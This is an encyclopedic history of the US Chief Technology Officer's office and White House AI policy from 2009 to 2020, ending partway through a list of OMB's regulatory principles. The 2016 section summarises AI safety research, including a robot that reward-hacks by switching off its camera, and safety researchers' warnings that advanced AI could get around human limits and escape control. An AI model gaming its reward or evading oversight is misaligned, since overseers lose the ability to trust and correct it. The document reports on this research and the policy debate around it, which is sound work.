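# The US Chief Technology Officer in the White House and its role in AI policy, 2009–2026

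## The post, its powers and its first holders, 2009–2015

The US Chief Technology Officer (US CTO) is a White House adviser on technology policy. The CTO works with a few deputies and other staff in the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which Congress set up in 1976 to advise the president. Barack Obama created the post in 2009. Five people have held it: Aneesh Chopra, Todd Park and Megan Smith under Obama, Michael Kratsios in Donald Trump's first term and, after a vacancy that outlasted Joe Biden's presidency, Ethan Klein.

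During the 2008 campaign, Obama wanted a chief technology officer to secure government networks, open up public records and give firefighters and police from different places a common wireless network. His first description of the job did not include artificial intelligence, which became part of it later through White House work on data and on software that scores people.

### What the US CTO can and cannot do

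The US CTO has less authority than the title suggests. A company's chief technology officer usually chooses the technology the company uses, but the US CTO runs no agency's computers. Each agency has a chief information officer who does that. The federal Chief Information Officer, who oversees this work across the government, sits in a different part of the White House, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which reviews agencies' budgets and rules and can issue instructions to them. From 2002, OMB also had its own chief technology officer, Norman Lorentz, who worked on the design of federal computer systems.

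OSTP has limited powers of its own. Under the sections of the U.S. Code that cover it, the director's main function is to give advice on science, engineering and technology, and associate directors do the work the director assigns. Those sections don't authorize OSTP to make rules that bind companies or agencies.

OSTP also does not control money beyond its own small budget. Blevins (2023) describes the yearly budget process in *The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP)*. OSTP and OMB first write a joint memorandum on research priorities. Agencies then draft their budgets with advice from OSTP and send them to OMB, but OSTP does not review the finished proposals before agencies submit them. OSTP then helps OMB check the proposals against the president's priorities. The president, the OMB director and the Cabinet make the final choices. A US CTO who wants more money for machine learning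 research, for example, can argue for it at several stages but has no vote in the final decision.

The office's best tool for getting agencies to act is the National Science and Technology Council (NSTC), which President Bill Clinton created in 1993 by executive order (a written instruction to federal agencies, which a later president can revoke). The president chairs the council and Cabinet secretaries sit on it, but Blevins notes that it rarely meets at that level. OSTP staff and agency officials do the work in committees and working groups, where they write joint research plans and divide up tasks. The council has no appropriation of its own and relies on contributions from the agencies, which came to about $12 million in the 2010 budget year. Some experts think it has too little authority over them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Office of Science and Technology Policy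 (OSTP)* (2019). In 2022 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, was still urging OSTP to use the council's committees better and to track what agencies had done.

OSTP is also small. Its budget paid for the equivalent of 19 full-time staff in 2018, the fewest since the early 1990s, while OMB had 469 in 2021. OSTP also relies on fellows and on employees on loan from other agencies, which continue to pay their salaries. Under Obama, they made up about two-thirds of the office.

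A US CTO can advise the president, bring agencies together and draft reports or orders for others to issue. Whether anyone acts on them depends a good deal on who is president and how much that president listens to the CTO.

### A post created without a law

Obama announced the plan for a federal chief technology officer in November 2007 and named Chopra, then Virginia's secretary of technology, on 18 April 2009. Congress had passed no law on the subject. The Congressional Research Service's *A Federal Chief Technology Officer in the Obama Administration* (June 2010) found that the White House had still not written a position description.

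Obama also nominated Chopra as OSTP's associate director for technology, a post that requires Senate consent under the 1976 law, and the Senate voted on that nomination on 21 May 2009. OSTP told the researchers that this position and the CTO post were distinct and that one person happened to hold both. The next two CTOs, Park and Smith, were not associate directors, so the Senate never voted on them. Kratsios was an associate director, and the Senate confirmed him in 2019.

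The CTOs' third title, assistant to the president, mattered more from day to day. Obama gave all three early CTOs this senior White House rank, which needs no confirmation. Chopra said in a December 2009 interview that it made him one of 25 advisers who met every morning in the West Wing. It also made the chain of command odd, because Chopra held the same rank as OSTP's director, John Holdren, but reported to him as an associate director. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that Chopra's account of the job, making sure that technology had a voice across all policy, was close to what presidents had normally asked of their science adviser. It also warned of "turf wars" with OMB and several other offices.

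Some members of Congress wanted to establish the post in law. In April 2009 Representative Gerald Connolly introduced a bill to create a separate Office of the Chief Technology Officer in the White House, with thirteen duties. The bill never left committee. In May 2010 the House agreed by voice vote to add similar provisions to a defence bill, including a requirement for a yearly report to Congress.

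The law that Congress eventually passed does far less. Section 604 of the American Innovation and Competitiveness Act, which Obama signed on 6 January 2017, adds one subsection to the 1976 statute. The Congressional Record (2016) reprints the text, which says "the President is authorized to designate 1 of the Associate Directors" as a US CTO. Congress attached no duties, staff or budget.

The Sunlight Foundation, which campaigned for open government, welcomed the change in *Congress makes the role of U.S. chief technology officer permanent* (2017). The foundation was right that the statutory CTO now needs Senate confirmation, because every associate director does. But "permanent" is too strong, since the law allows a president to designate a CTO without requiring it, and Biden never filled the post. The foundation also saw a drawback in the new arrangement, because an associate director reports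 to the head of OSTP rather than directly to the president. It urged Trump to keep the CTO's rank as assistant to the president, which no statute guarantees.

### Chopra, Park and Smith

Chopra had no power to give agencies orders, so he worked as a convener. He focused on health-care technology, technical standards and open data, meaning government data that anyone can download and reuse. The best-documented example of his approach is the Open Government Directive of 2009, which told agencies to publish information in formats that computers can read and to write plans for becoming more open. Chopra's office ran a month-long public consultation through wikis and blogs, sifted more than 1,000 responses and fed the ideas into the draft. OMB issued the directive because, unlike Chopra's office, it could instruct agencies.

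Chopra told a Senate task force about prize competitions, open standards and efforts to put research to use, but the Congressional Research Service could not tell from the testimony what part the CTO had played in them. His staff at the time consisted of three deputies and an assistant deputy.

Park replaced Chopra in March 2012. He had founded companies before becoming the first chief technology officer of the Department of Health and Human Services, where he pushed for the release of health data, and he continued that open-data work in the White House. HealthCare.gov, the government's site for buying insurance under Obama's health-care law, failed when it opened in October 2013, and Park helped repair it. The Sunlight Foundation credits him with a crucial role in the repair and describes him "working himself to exhaustion".

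After the HealthCare.gov rescue, the administration set up the US Digital Service in August 2014. Its engineers and designers, many of them from technology companies, would go into agencies and fix important public services. Its first head was Mikey Dickerson, a former Google engineer who had worked on the rescue. Although the US CTO had been prominent in that effort, the administration put the Digital Service in OMB, alongside the federal Chief Information Officer, rather than in the CTO's office. This made sense because repairing an agency's systems means working inside that agency, and OMB had the standing to arrange it. It also left the CTO's office freer to work on policy.

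Park stepped down at the end of August 2014, and Obama named Smith on 4 September. Smith had trained as a mechanical engineer at MIT and spent nearly a decade at Google, and the Sunlight Foundation counted her as the first US CTO with a technical background. She continued the open-data work and tried to widen the range of people who go into technology. The office's work on AI also began under her. She kept the same rank as her predecessors throughout her tenure, and *Exit Memo* (Holdren and Smith, 2017) lists both her and Holdren as assistants to the president.

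In February 2015 DJ Patil joined as the first US Chief Data Scientist. Unlike the Digital Service, this post was part of the CTO's office, and it was still on the CTO's team in OSTP when Blevins described the office in 2023. Patil gave the office a senior official who focused on how organisations use their data.

### From big data to algorithms

On 17 January 2014, in a speech about reforming US intelligence gathering, Obama asked John Podesta, a senior counsellor, to spend 90 days on a wider study of "big data". The term refers to collections of information too large, too varied or too fast-moving for older methods of analysis. The Executive Office of the President published the resulting report, *Big Data*, in 2014.

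Podesta, rather than the CTO, led the report. Holdren signed it along with two Cabinet secretaries and the president's economic adviser, but Park did not. OSTP did much of the outreach. It helped organise conferences at MIT, New York University and Berkeley, and its call for public comment drew more than 70 responses. Podesta's group called the review a scoping exercise and did not try to write a complete policy.

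The group had set out to study privacy, but it also became concerned about discrimination, an unexpected issue that PBS reported came up in meetings with outsiders. Civil rights leaders told officials about employers who used data to map where job applicants lived and then rated them on it, particularly for low-paid service jobs. In their letter to the president, Podesta and the other signatories called it a significant finding that big data could "eclipse longstanding civil rights protections" in housing, credit, employment, health and education. They recommended that the government's main civil rights and consumer protection agencies gain more technical expertise and investigate such practices. The ACLU, a civil liberties group, welcomed the recommendation.

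Two years later, in May 2016, the CTO's office addressed the subject directly when Smith, Patil and Cecilia Muñoz, head of the White House Domestic Policy Council, published a report on algorithmic systems and civil rights. An algorithmic system here is software that turns data about people into a score, ranking or recommendation. Many such systems use machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in past records instead of following rules a person wrote. The report is 24 pages long, according to mathbabe's *White House report on big data and civil rights* (2016), and covers cases in credit, employment, higher education and criminal justice.

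The White House report on big data and discrimination starts from the premise that a data-driven system can still be unfair. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *White House Releases Report on Big Data and Discrimination*, the report attributes the problem both to the input data, which may be incomplete or badly chosen, and to the workings of the algorithm itself.

The hiring case in Nextgov's *White House* (2016) resembles the one that civil rights leaders had raised in 2014. An employer wants staff who will stay, and its software learns that people who live near their work generally stay longer, so it ranks nearby applicants higher. The software has no data on race or income, but both are correlated with where Americans live, so distance acts as a proxy for them.

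Suppose 100 people from each of two racial groups apply for a job, all equally able. Sixty in the first group live within five miles of the office, and 20 in the second. If the employer interviews everyone within five miles and no one else, members of the first group are three times as likely to get an interview. Deleting race from the records would not help, because the rule never used it. More data might not help either. If nearby staff do stay longer, a larger sample will only give the software stronger evidence for favoring them. The employer will see the problem only by comparing results for the two groups, and must then decide whether a somewhat longer average stay justifies the exclusion.

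In a different hiring example, from GovInsider's *US report warns on big data discrimination*, the fault lies in a choice that a person makes. A start-up looks for people who took an early interest in computing, a criterion that favours men even though it may sound like a reasonable sign of talent. In the credit case, people who are not used to dealing with large institutions may not know how to correct an error in the complex calculation behind their credit score.

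Smith, Patil and Muñoz also noted that the same kind of hiring software can search for qualified people from groups that employers tend to overlook. In *The White House is Starting to Get it Right on Big Data*, New (2016) considered this a clear improvement on the 2014 review, which he thought had focused on almost entirely hypothetical harms. His criticism partly applies to the later report too, because its commuting example shows how discrimination could happen but not how often it did.

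The three officials urged agencies and companies to invest in research, technical leadership and cross-training, ExecutiveGov reported. They also wanted more accountability and standards for using these systems in government and business, and they asked computer and data science programmes to promote fairness, according to Schneier on Security's *White House Report on Big Data Discrimination* (2016). The recommendations were modest and included no new rules, so an employer whose software favoured short commutes had no new duty to check what the software was doing. The officials said their purpose was "not to offer remedies" but to start discussion, research and action.

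## The 2016 reports on artificial intelligence

In the same month as the report on algorithms and civil rights, the CTO's office began a wider project on AI. Ed Felten, a Princeton computer scientist who had been Smith's deputy since May 2015, announced it on 3 May 2016 in a post republished by Robohub as *White House launches public workshops on AI issues*. OSTP would co-host four public workshops and use them to prepare a public report later that year. The NSTC also set up a Subcommittee on Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence to coordinate the agencies' work.

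The CTO's staff held several of the subcommittee's main jobs. Felten co-chaired it with Michael Garris, a scientist at the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Terah Lyons, a policy adviser to Smith, was its executive secretary and handled the public comments. She later became the first executive director of the Partnership on AI, which brings together technology companies and non-profit groups. The subcommittee's members came from seven White House offices and twenty departments and agencies, including the CIA and the Social Security Administration. They were to follow progress in AI, share what they learned and advise on research priorities.

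### The workshops and the request for information

The first of the four workshops Felten had announced, on law and governance, took place in Seattle on 24 May. The others were in Washington on AI for social good (7 June), in Pittsburgh on safety and control (28 June) and in New York on social and economic effects (7 July). The October report's total is five because it includes an event at Palo Alto on 23 June, which OSTP and Stanford ran during an international summit on entrepreneurship. More than 2,000 people attended in person.

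The Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence* (2016) appeared in the Federal Register on 27 June, after three of the five events, and gave people until 22 July to reply in no more than 2,000 words. The first four of its eleven topics matched the themes of the original workshops. Most of the others were about research and education, including the biggest gaps in AI research, the training students would need and the data sets that could speed up progress. OSTP also asked whether prizes, or advance promises to buy a product once somebody had developed it, could encourage useful applications. The last topic was anything else people thought OSTP should consider.

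Felten and Lyons (2016), in *Public Input and Next Steps on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, reported 161 replies from individuals, universities, companies and non-profit groups. OSTP published all of them on 6 September. Respondents generally thought that the government should not broadly regulate AI research or practice at that time.

### The October report and its 23 recommendations

Felten and Garris's subcommittee developed the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). The council's Committee on Technology reviewed the report and agreed with its contents, and Holdren and Smith signed it on 12 October. Its recommendations fall into seven groups.

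| Subject | Numbers | Main proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Public benefit | 1–2 | Try AI on social problems; release more government data for training AI |
| Use in government | 3–4 | Help agencies apply AI; share good practice among them |
| Regulation and transport | 5–9 | Bring technical experts into rule-making; share safety data; modernise air traffic control; keep adapting the rules for self-driving cars and drones |
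| Research and workforce | 10–14 | Monitor progress at home and abroad; put basic research first; study the supply of AI workers |
| Jobs | 15 | Publish a second report on automation by the end of the year |
| Fairness and safety | 16–19 | Check systems that affect individuals; review the terms of federal grants; teach ethics; develop AI safety engineering |
| International affairs and security | 20–23 | Plan work with other countries; connect AI and cybersecurity policy; finish a policy on autonomous weapons |

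Nineteen of the 23 recommendations are for the federal government, and the others are for industry, universities, professional societies and institutions in general. None is binding. Many call for an agency to "explore", "consider" or "develop" something, and only the one on jobs has a deadline. Robohub's *White House releases reports focusing on opportunities and challenges of AI* (2016) criticized the White House for leaving most of the bigger questions to future legislators. The criticism is fair, although an advisory office with three months left under its president could not have settled many of those questions.

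### Start with the rules that already exist

For products that contain AI, such as cars and aircraft, the subcommittee advised officials to first compare the risks that AI adds with the risks it removes. If existing rules cover a risk, officials should check whether those rules are good enough and, if not, adapt them. If the change would raise costs or slow down a useful product, they should look for a cheaper way to get the same safety and fairness.

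Drones, for example, did not need a new regulator because the Federal Aviation Administration already regulated aircraft, but commercial operators could fly them only on a limited basis. In August 2016 the agency's new rule let businesses fly drones under 55 pounds more widely, provided a licensed operator kept the drone in sight, flew by day, stayed at or below 400 feet and avoided flying over people. The agency planned to relax these limits as evidence of safe operation built up, and it had set aside six test sites where companies could gather some of that evidence.

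Evidence of safety is harder to get for self-driving cars. American drivers cause about one death for every 100 million miles, so even a dangerous car can go a long way without killing anyone. If a company's cars drove 10 million miles without a death, that would be weak evidence that they are safer than human drivers, who would do the same about nine times in ten. To be 95 per cent confident that its cars are no deadlier than human drivers, the company would need about 300 million miles without a death. Records of minor crashes and near misses would help, but the car industry had no system for sharing them like the one in commercial aviation. The subcommittee therefore asked the Department of Transportation to work with companies on sharing data.

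The approach works best where a capable regulator already exists. It gives less guidance on software that no agency oversees, or whose harms no single law clearly covers. In its December report on jobs, the White House acknowledged one such gap by suggesting that hiring algorithms might call for additional legal protections.

### Fairness, safety and weapons

The subcommittee continued the two big data reports' work on fairness. It cited evidence from the news organisation ProPublica that a commercial tool some judges used to predict reoffending gave racially biased scores. It also rejected the idea that an algorithm is biased only if its developers are. An example from the computer scientist Moritz Hardt shows why. A website trains a program to detect false names, and the program learns that a first name nobody else has is more likely to be invented. Most first names recur among 9,900 users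 from the majority population, but many appear only once among 100 users from a minority with its own naming traditions, so the program wrongly flags more of the minority's names. The problem remains even if the data represent the population perfectly, because it comes from the size of the group.

The subcommittee wanted federal agencies to test any system that helps make important decisions about individuals. It also asked agencies that fund states and cities to review their grant terms so that any AI system bought with the money would be reasonably transparent and supported by evidence. This was one of the report's stronger ideas because a grant condition, unlike advice, can bind the recipient.

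The safety chapter drew heavily on "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a 2016 paper whose first author, Dario Amodei, spoke at the Pittsburgh workshop. Amodei was then at Google Brain, according to MIRI (2016), and later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. The paper uses a cleaning robot to describe five problems:

- **Side effects:** the robot knocks over a vase because that lets it clean faster.
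- **Reward hacking:** its designers reward it for seeing no mess, so it switches off its camera.
- **Oversight:** its owners can't check every decision, such as whether to throw away something that may belong to somebody.
- **Exploration:** it tries out new ways of mopping and puts a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- **Changed conditions:** it learns habits on a factory floor that are dangerous in an office.

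The subcommittee proposed making AI more like older branches of engineering. Aircraft and power plant engineers have established ways to test a system and document the case that it is safe, whereas machine learning still relied a good deal on intuition and trial and error.

The subcommittee was more cautious about weapons. A 2012 Defense Department directive required senior officials to review any weapon that could select and attack targets with lethal force by itself, before formal development and again before the military could field it. The directive neither banned nor encouraged such weapons. The subcommittee supported this position and said that all weapons must comply with international humanitarian law, including the duty to distinguish civilians from combatants. It noted that "meaningful human control", which some other governments were discussing, had no agreed definition. Its last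 recommendation was to finish a single, government-wide policy on autonomous weapons.

### The argument about superhuman AI

The report distinguishes narrow AI, which handles one kind of task such as translation, from general AI, a hypothetical system at least as capable as a person at all cognitive tasks. The Committee on Technology wrote that it shared the consensus among private-sector experts that general AI was at least decades away. In their covering letter, Holdren and Smith called it very unlikely within 20 years.

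The committee considered the possibility that AI systems could design better AI systems until machines far surpassed people and escaped their control. It concluded that this should have little effect on current policy, mainly because the government should do almost exactly the same things in the near and medium term whether or not the fear was justified. The committee thought the best preparation was to work on the security, privacy and safety problems that AI already caused and to fund research on its longer-term capabilities. Superintelligence deserved some attention, but it "should not be the main driver of public policy for AI".

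The timetable looks less certain from the report's evidence than the word "consensus" suggests. In one survey it cites, half of the AI researchers thought there was at least an even chance of general AI by 2040. A footnote gives a range of expert opinion from 2030 to centuries in the future. Another cites a review which found that technology forecasts looking more than ten years ahead were rarely better than coin flips. That is an equally good reason to distrust predictions that general AI is close and predictions that it is far away.

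The claim that the right policies are the same either way matters more, since it could hold even if the timetable were wrong. Some AI safety researchers had already given reasons to doubt it in their replies to OSTP that summer. *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), collects several of these replies. MIRI is a non-profit that studies how to keep very capable AI systems under control. Andrew Critch, a MIRI researcher, argued that such systems might find clever ways around the limits people set for them. Machine learning researchers often build something and see what happens, which is useful with today's systems. Critch thought this would be the wrong approach to a superintelligent machine, and that researchers should start on a theory that could predict its behaviour before anyone switched it on. If that is right,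 fixing current problems may be poor preparation for later ones.

In its main reply, MIRI also warned that in a race, developers who fear losing to a rival have a reason to cut corners on safety. It wanted governments to encourage companies and countries to cooperate. A government would have much more reason to start on this early if it took the danger seriously than if it dismissed it. The report recommends exchanging information and working on research with other countries, but not in order to prevent a race.

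The committee recommended investing in research and watching for warning signs. It wanted senior officials to receive regular reports on AI milestones, and the researchers it consulted suggested three kinds of milestone. One was a system that could handle broad, loosely defined work, such as a robot that cleans a house as well as a person does. Another was a single method that could replace several specialised ones. The third, and the most common technical suggestion, was progress in transfer learning, where a system uses what it learned from one task to learn another faster. The subcommittee also foresaw that competition might make companies more secretive and progress harder to follow. It did not say what the government should do once a milestone was reached, so officials might have been warned of a development without having a plan for it.

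In 2016 the safety researchers' views were close to the White House's. MIRI, which had itself advised against broad regulation, called the report "very promising" and its policy recommendations on general AI reasonable. Other replies were much less sympathetic to MIRI's concerns. The US Chamber of Commerce wrote that fears of rogue AI were based on a misunderstanding of the technology. Stephen Smith of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence said most researchers were sceptical about superintelligence, although he also wanted more money for safety research.

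Obama expressed a similar view in an interview with *WIRED* that October. He said general AI was still "a reasonably long way away" and that he had told his national security team to worry more about near-term threats. But he saw "some prudence in thinking about benchmarks" that would show general intelligence approaching, perhaps over three to five decades, so that a later generation could prepare. This was close to the subcommittee's advice on milestones. The White House arranged an AI event for its Frontiers Conference, which Obama hosted in Pittsburgh the day after the report came out.

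### The research plan

The *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* came out alongside the October report. Felten and Garris's subcommittee asked for it, but the drafting went to NITRD, the long-standing programme through which federal agencies coordinate computing research. It has seven strategies:

1. Make long-term investments in AI research.
2. Develop effective ways for people and AI systems to work together.
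3. Understand and address the ethical, legal and social effects of AI.
4. Ensure that AI systems are safe and secure.
5. Develop shared public data sets and environments for training and testing AI.
6. Measure and evaluate AI through standards and benchmarks.
7. Better understand the need for AI researchers.

The fourth strategy is the closest the White House came to a programme for AI safety. It covers explaining what AI systems do, testing them and protecting them from attack. It also includes research on long-term safety and on giving AI systems goals that match human values, concerns that had little place in policy at the time.

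The government spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified research in AI-related technologies in 2015, and preliminary estimates put the figure for 2016 at $1.2 billion. The October report argued for spending more because companies tend to neglect basic research when they pay the whole cost and everyone shares the benefit. Some economists estimated that total research spending was only a quarter to a half of the best level for growth. The plan set priorities but did not assign money to them.

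### The December report on jobs

The Executive Office of the President's *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* (2016) followed on 20 December, meeting the deadline. The CTO's office had a smaller part in this report. Smith signed it with four other officials: Holdren, Muñoz, Jason Furman of the Council of Economic Advisers and Jeffrey Zients of the National Economic Council. Furman's council made the main calculations, and OMB staff also contributed.

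Estimates of the share of American jobs at risk from automation over the next decade or two ranged from 9 to 47 per cent, largely because researchers counted different things. Carl Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford, who produced the high figure, asked AI experts which whole occupations machines could take over. OECD researchers, who produced the low figure, looked at the separate tasks within each job. They found far fewer jobs that could disappear completely, because a machine might do several of a worker's tasks and still leave enough for a person to do.

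Both methods suggested that low-paid and less educated workers were most exposed. Furman's council sorted Frey and Osborne's results by pay and found that 83 per cent of jobs paying less than $20 an hour would come under pressure from automation, compared with 31 per cent of jobs paying $20 to $40 and 4 per cent of those paying more than $40. The accompanying chart labels the same numbers as median probabilities of automation, a different measure, so they show the pattern more reliably than the exact shares of jobs. The OECD researchers found that 44 per cent of workers who had not finished high school were in highly automatable jobs, compared with 1 per cent of those with at least a bachelor's degree.

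The council made its own estimate of how many driving jobs self-driving vehicles could eliminate or substantially change. It started with about 3.7 million jobs and judged what share of each type the technology might replace. For heavy trucks, it chose 80 to 100 per cent of nearly 1.7 million jobs, or 1.3 to 1.7 million. For school buses, it chose 30 to 40 per cent, because someone would still have to look after the children. The total across all types was 2.2 to 3.1 million jobs. This excludes any new jobs, and the council warned that the change could take years or decades.

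Millions of lost jobs need not mean mass unemployment. Shrinking and closing businesses already eliminated about 6 per cent of American jobs every three months, and slightly more new ones usually appeared. But studies of earlier layoffs found that workers' pay was still at least 10 per cent lower ten years later. *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* also discussed the possibility that AI would greatly reduce the need for human work, though it described this as speculative and higher wages and more leisure as the most plausible outcome.

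"Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy" proposed three strategies. The first was to invest in AI, including in a larger and more diverse workforce to develop it. The second was to improve education, from early childhood to job training for adults. The third was to help workers through the change by strengthening unemployment insurance, health coverage and food aid, increasing their bargaining power, and offering wage insurance, which tops up the pay of people who have to take worse-paid jobs. In 2014 the United States spent 0.1 per cent of its national income on programmes such as retraining and job-search help, while other OECD countries averaged 0.6 per cent.

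*Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy*, the December report, acknowledged that most of the policies it recommended would be important even without AI. The October report had used similar reasoning about superintelligence. This reasoning is sensible when forecasts are poor, since the policies can do good whichever forecast is right. It also meant that the White House's response to AI consisted largely of policies the Obama administration already wanted.

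### After the change of president

Donald Trump took office a month after the December report. Obama's team left, and the Senate did not confirm a new US CTO until Kratsios in 2019.

Of the 2016 reports, the research plan had the most lasting influence. In September 2018, NITRD used its *Request for Information on Update to the 2016 National Artificial Intelligence Research* (2018) to ask the public what the government should add to the plan, remove from it or change. The Trump administration was therefore working from Obama's plan, and it published an update in 2019. It also kept the preference for adapting existing rules before writing new ones.

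The proposals for workers were less successful. Wage insurance and a stronger safety net needed money and new laws, and the incoming administration did not take up the package.

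## Michael Kratsios and the American AI Initiative, 2017–2020

Michael Kratsios ran the CTO's office for more than two years before he became US CTO. Trump made him deputy CTO in March 2017, and the Senate confirmed him as CTO on 1 August 2019. The American AI Initiative, the federal AI programme he led, began in February 2019, while he was still deputy CTO.

Kratsios had a politics degree from Princeton and had been chief of staff to the technology investor Peter Thiel. By the end of March 2017 he was almost the only person left in the CTO's office, and that November he hoped to hire fifteen people. OSTP had no Senate-confirmed director until Kelvin Droegemeier, a meteorologist, arrived in January 2019. Until then, Kratsios and two colleagues ran all of OSTP.

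He still had some say over research budgets. In August 2017 he and Mick Mulvaney, the director of OMB, signed the yearly memorandum on research priorities, which listed machine learning and autonomous systems for the first time. Trump's next budget request named AI as a priority too.

### The 2018 summit and the Select Committee

On 10 May 2018 Kratsios hosted a White House summit on AI for American industry. More than 100 officials, academics and executives attended, and Purdue University's *White House artificial intelligence summit includes Purdue expert* (2018) reports that 38 companies took part. O'Brien's *Tech leaders push for more White House focus on AI* (2018) noted that Trump had barely mentioned AI in public by then. Intel's chief executive, Brian Krzanich, called for a national strategy with more research money and better access to government data.

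In his speech at a 2018 White House summit, Kratsios argued for light-touch regulation, meaning no new rules on AI unless a specific harm justifies them. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Summary of the 2018 White House Summit on AI for American Industry* (2018) reprints the speech. He said that most of AI's benefits and dangers were still unknown, so early rules would be aimed at "imaginary beasts", and that nobody had regulated flight before the Wright brothers took off. He also argued that detailed controls would fall behind the technology and strict ones would drive companies abroad. Drones were already delivering medicines in Rwanda, he said, but American rules prevented the same service in Raleigh.

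The aviation example only partly supports him. Congress began regulating civil aviation in 1926, partly because the industry wanted safety rules that would persuade people to fly. Waiting for evidence makes sense when early harms are small and reversible, but it is riskier when the first serious failure could do great harm.

Kratsios also announced a Select Committee on AI within the NSTC, made up of the government's most senior research officials. He chaired it with the heads of the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university research, and DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research. The subcommittee that had written the October 2016 report continued the detailed work under the Select Committee's direction. At its second meeting, on 30 November 2018, the Select Committee discussed how to update the 2016 research plan and use federal data and computers for AI research,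 according to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *NSTC Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence November 2018 Update* (2018).

### Executive Order 13859

Trump launched the American AI Initiative on 11 February 2019 by signing *Executive Order 13859*. The order makes the Select Committee responsible for coordination and lets the committee's three co-chairs decide which agencies have to carry out the programme. Although the order does not mention the US CTO, this arrangement gave Kratsios more influence than his title did.

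| Line of action | Who had to act | Task | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Agencies that do or fund research | Make AI a budget priority and report spending on it | Yearly |
| Data | OMB | Ask the public which federal data and models needed better access or quality | 12 May 2019 |
| Data | OMB | Update guidance on agencies' lists of data and source code | 11 June 2019 |
| Data | All agencies | Consider how to improve the data that AI researchers wanted most | 10 August 2019 |
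| Computing | Four departments, NASA and NSF | Give AI work priority on powerful computers | None |
| Computing | Select Committee | Recommend better ways for researchers to use cloud computing | 10 August 2019 |
| Standards | National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | Plan the government's part in setting technical standards | 10 August 2019 |
| Regulation | OMB | Issue guidance on regulating AI, after publishing a draft for comment | 10 August 2019 |
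| Regulation | Agencies with regulatory powers | Send OMB plans for following the guidance | 180 days after the guidance |
| Workforce | Agencies that give educational grants | Favour AI in existing fellowships and training | Yearly report |
| Workforce | Select Committee | Advise on AI education and job training | 12 May 2019 |
| International position | National security adviser | Write a plan to protect America's lead in AI from rivals | 11 June 2019 |

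The order let each agency decide how much to spend on research, but the new reports let the White House see the total. The data work was meant to help those outside government, such as a university or small company with a good idea for an AI system but no suitable data to train it on. Agencies had to protect privacy and security when they released more data. On the workforce, Trump told agencies to prefer American citizens where the law allowed.

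Internationally, Trump wanted the initiative to open foreign markets to American AI companies and to keep rivals from acquiring important technology, goals that could conflict. Only the second aim came with a specific task and a deadline, and officials could classify the resulting plan.

NIST finished its standards plan on 9 August, one day early. OMB's request for comments on data came out in July, about two months late, and its final guidance on regulation was fifteen months late. The delay pushed the agencies' own plans back to 17 May 2021, four months after Trump left office. The Department of Energy responded that August in *M-21-06* (2021), stating only that it had "no information" to give.

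### Plans and progress reports

The updated research plan, released in June 2019, kept the seven existing strategies and added an eighth, on partnerships among the government, universities, companies and allied countries. Members of the public had asked for more attention to working with industry.

NIST's plan left the lead on technical standards to the private sector. Such standards might set out how to measure an AI system's accuracy or test its security. NIST wanted agencies to do supporting research, join the groups that write standards and buy products that meet them.

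In September 2019 the White House held a second summit, on the government's own use of AI. The General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's buying, also set up a centre to help agencies adopt the technology. A progress report in November described successful federally funded AI research projects from 2016 to 2019, but it did not measure which kinds of research had worked best.

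Kratsios and his deputy, Lynne Parker, signed the introduction to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *American Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2020), which reviewed the programme's first year. The review lists documents, events and budget requests as achievements but includes much less about results, such as how many researchers had obtained new data or computing time.

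### The money

The order provided no new money, as critics objected. It asked agency heads only to budget an "appropriate" amount, subject to what Congress gave them. Because no president can appropriate money by executive order, Trump's later budget requests are a better test of how serious he was.

In September 2019, Kratsios presented the first count of non-defence AI research funding, a request for $973.5 million for the 2020 budget year. Federal News Network reported that this was nearly double the spending of three years earlier, but the comparison is unreliable because agencies had just adopted a new way of counting. The administration's request for all federal research on information technology was 3.4 per cent below the previous year's level, according to Federal Budget IQ's *White House Report Increases Focus on AI* (2019).

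In February 2020, the administration made a larger pledge, to double non-defence research spending on AI and quantum information science by 2022, in the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *President Trump's FY 2021 Budget Commits to Double Investments in Key Industries* (2020). The National Science and Technology Council's *NITRD Supplement to the President's FY2021 Budget* (2020) lists the administration's five "Industries of the Future" as these two fields, advanced communications such as 5G, advanced manufacturing and biotechnology.

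For 2021 Trump requested $1.5 billion for non-defence AI research. NITRD's *AI R&D Investments Dashboard* puts this at 54.3 per cent above his 2020 request but only 34.4 per cent above what Congress provided for 2020. Congress must therefore have provided about $1.12 billion for 2020, some 15 per cent more than he had requested. Doubling the 2020 request would have required about $1.95 billion in 2022, and the 2021 request covered a little over half of the increase needed.

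NSF was to receive more than half of the $1.5 billion. It had spent $465 million on AI in 2019, and the National Science Foundation's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* gives the 2021 request as $868 million. Schwarber (2021) reported in *Final FY21 Appropriations* that Congress agreed to the full amount, but only as a maximum.

But Trump had also proposed cutting NSF's total budget by 6.5 per cent, from $8.28 billion to $7.74 billion, so the money for AI's growth would have come from other sciences. Congress rejected the cut and gave NSF $8.49 billion, according to AAU's *FY21 NSF Appropriations* (2020). The White House deserves credit for making AI a priority, but Congress provided enough money to increase AI funding without taking it from other sciences.

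The Biden administration wrote the budget request for 2022, the last year of the pledge. It continued the yearly count of AI spending in the National Science and Technology Council's *NITRD and NAIIO Supplement to the President's FY2022 Budget* (2021).

### Ten principles for regulators

The order gave the job of writing guidance on regulation to OMB, working with OSTP and two other White House offices. Russell Vought, OMB's director, issued the final version on 17 November 2020. Vought (2020), in *Guidance for Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Applications*, gave agencies ten principles for AI that companies and others use outside the federal government:

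1. **Public trust in AI:** encourage reliable systems, since people will not adopt technology they distrust.
2. **Public participation:** let people comment at every stage of making a rule.
3. **Scientific integrity and information quality:** use good evidence and explain why a rule is necessary.
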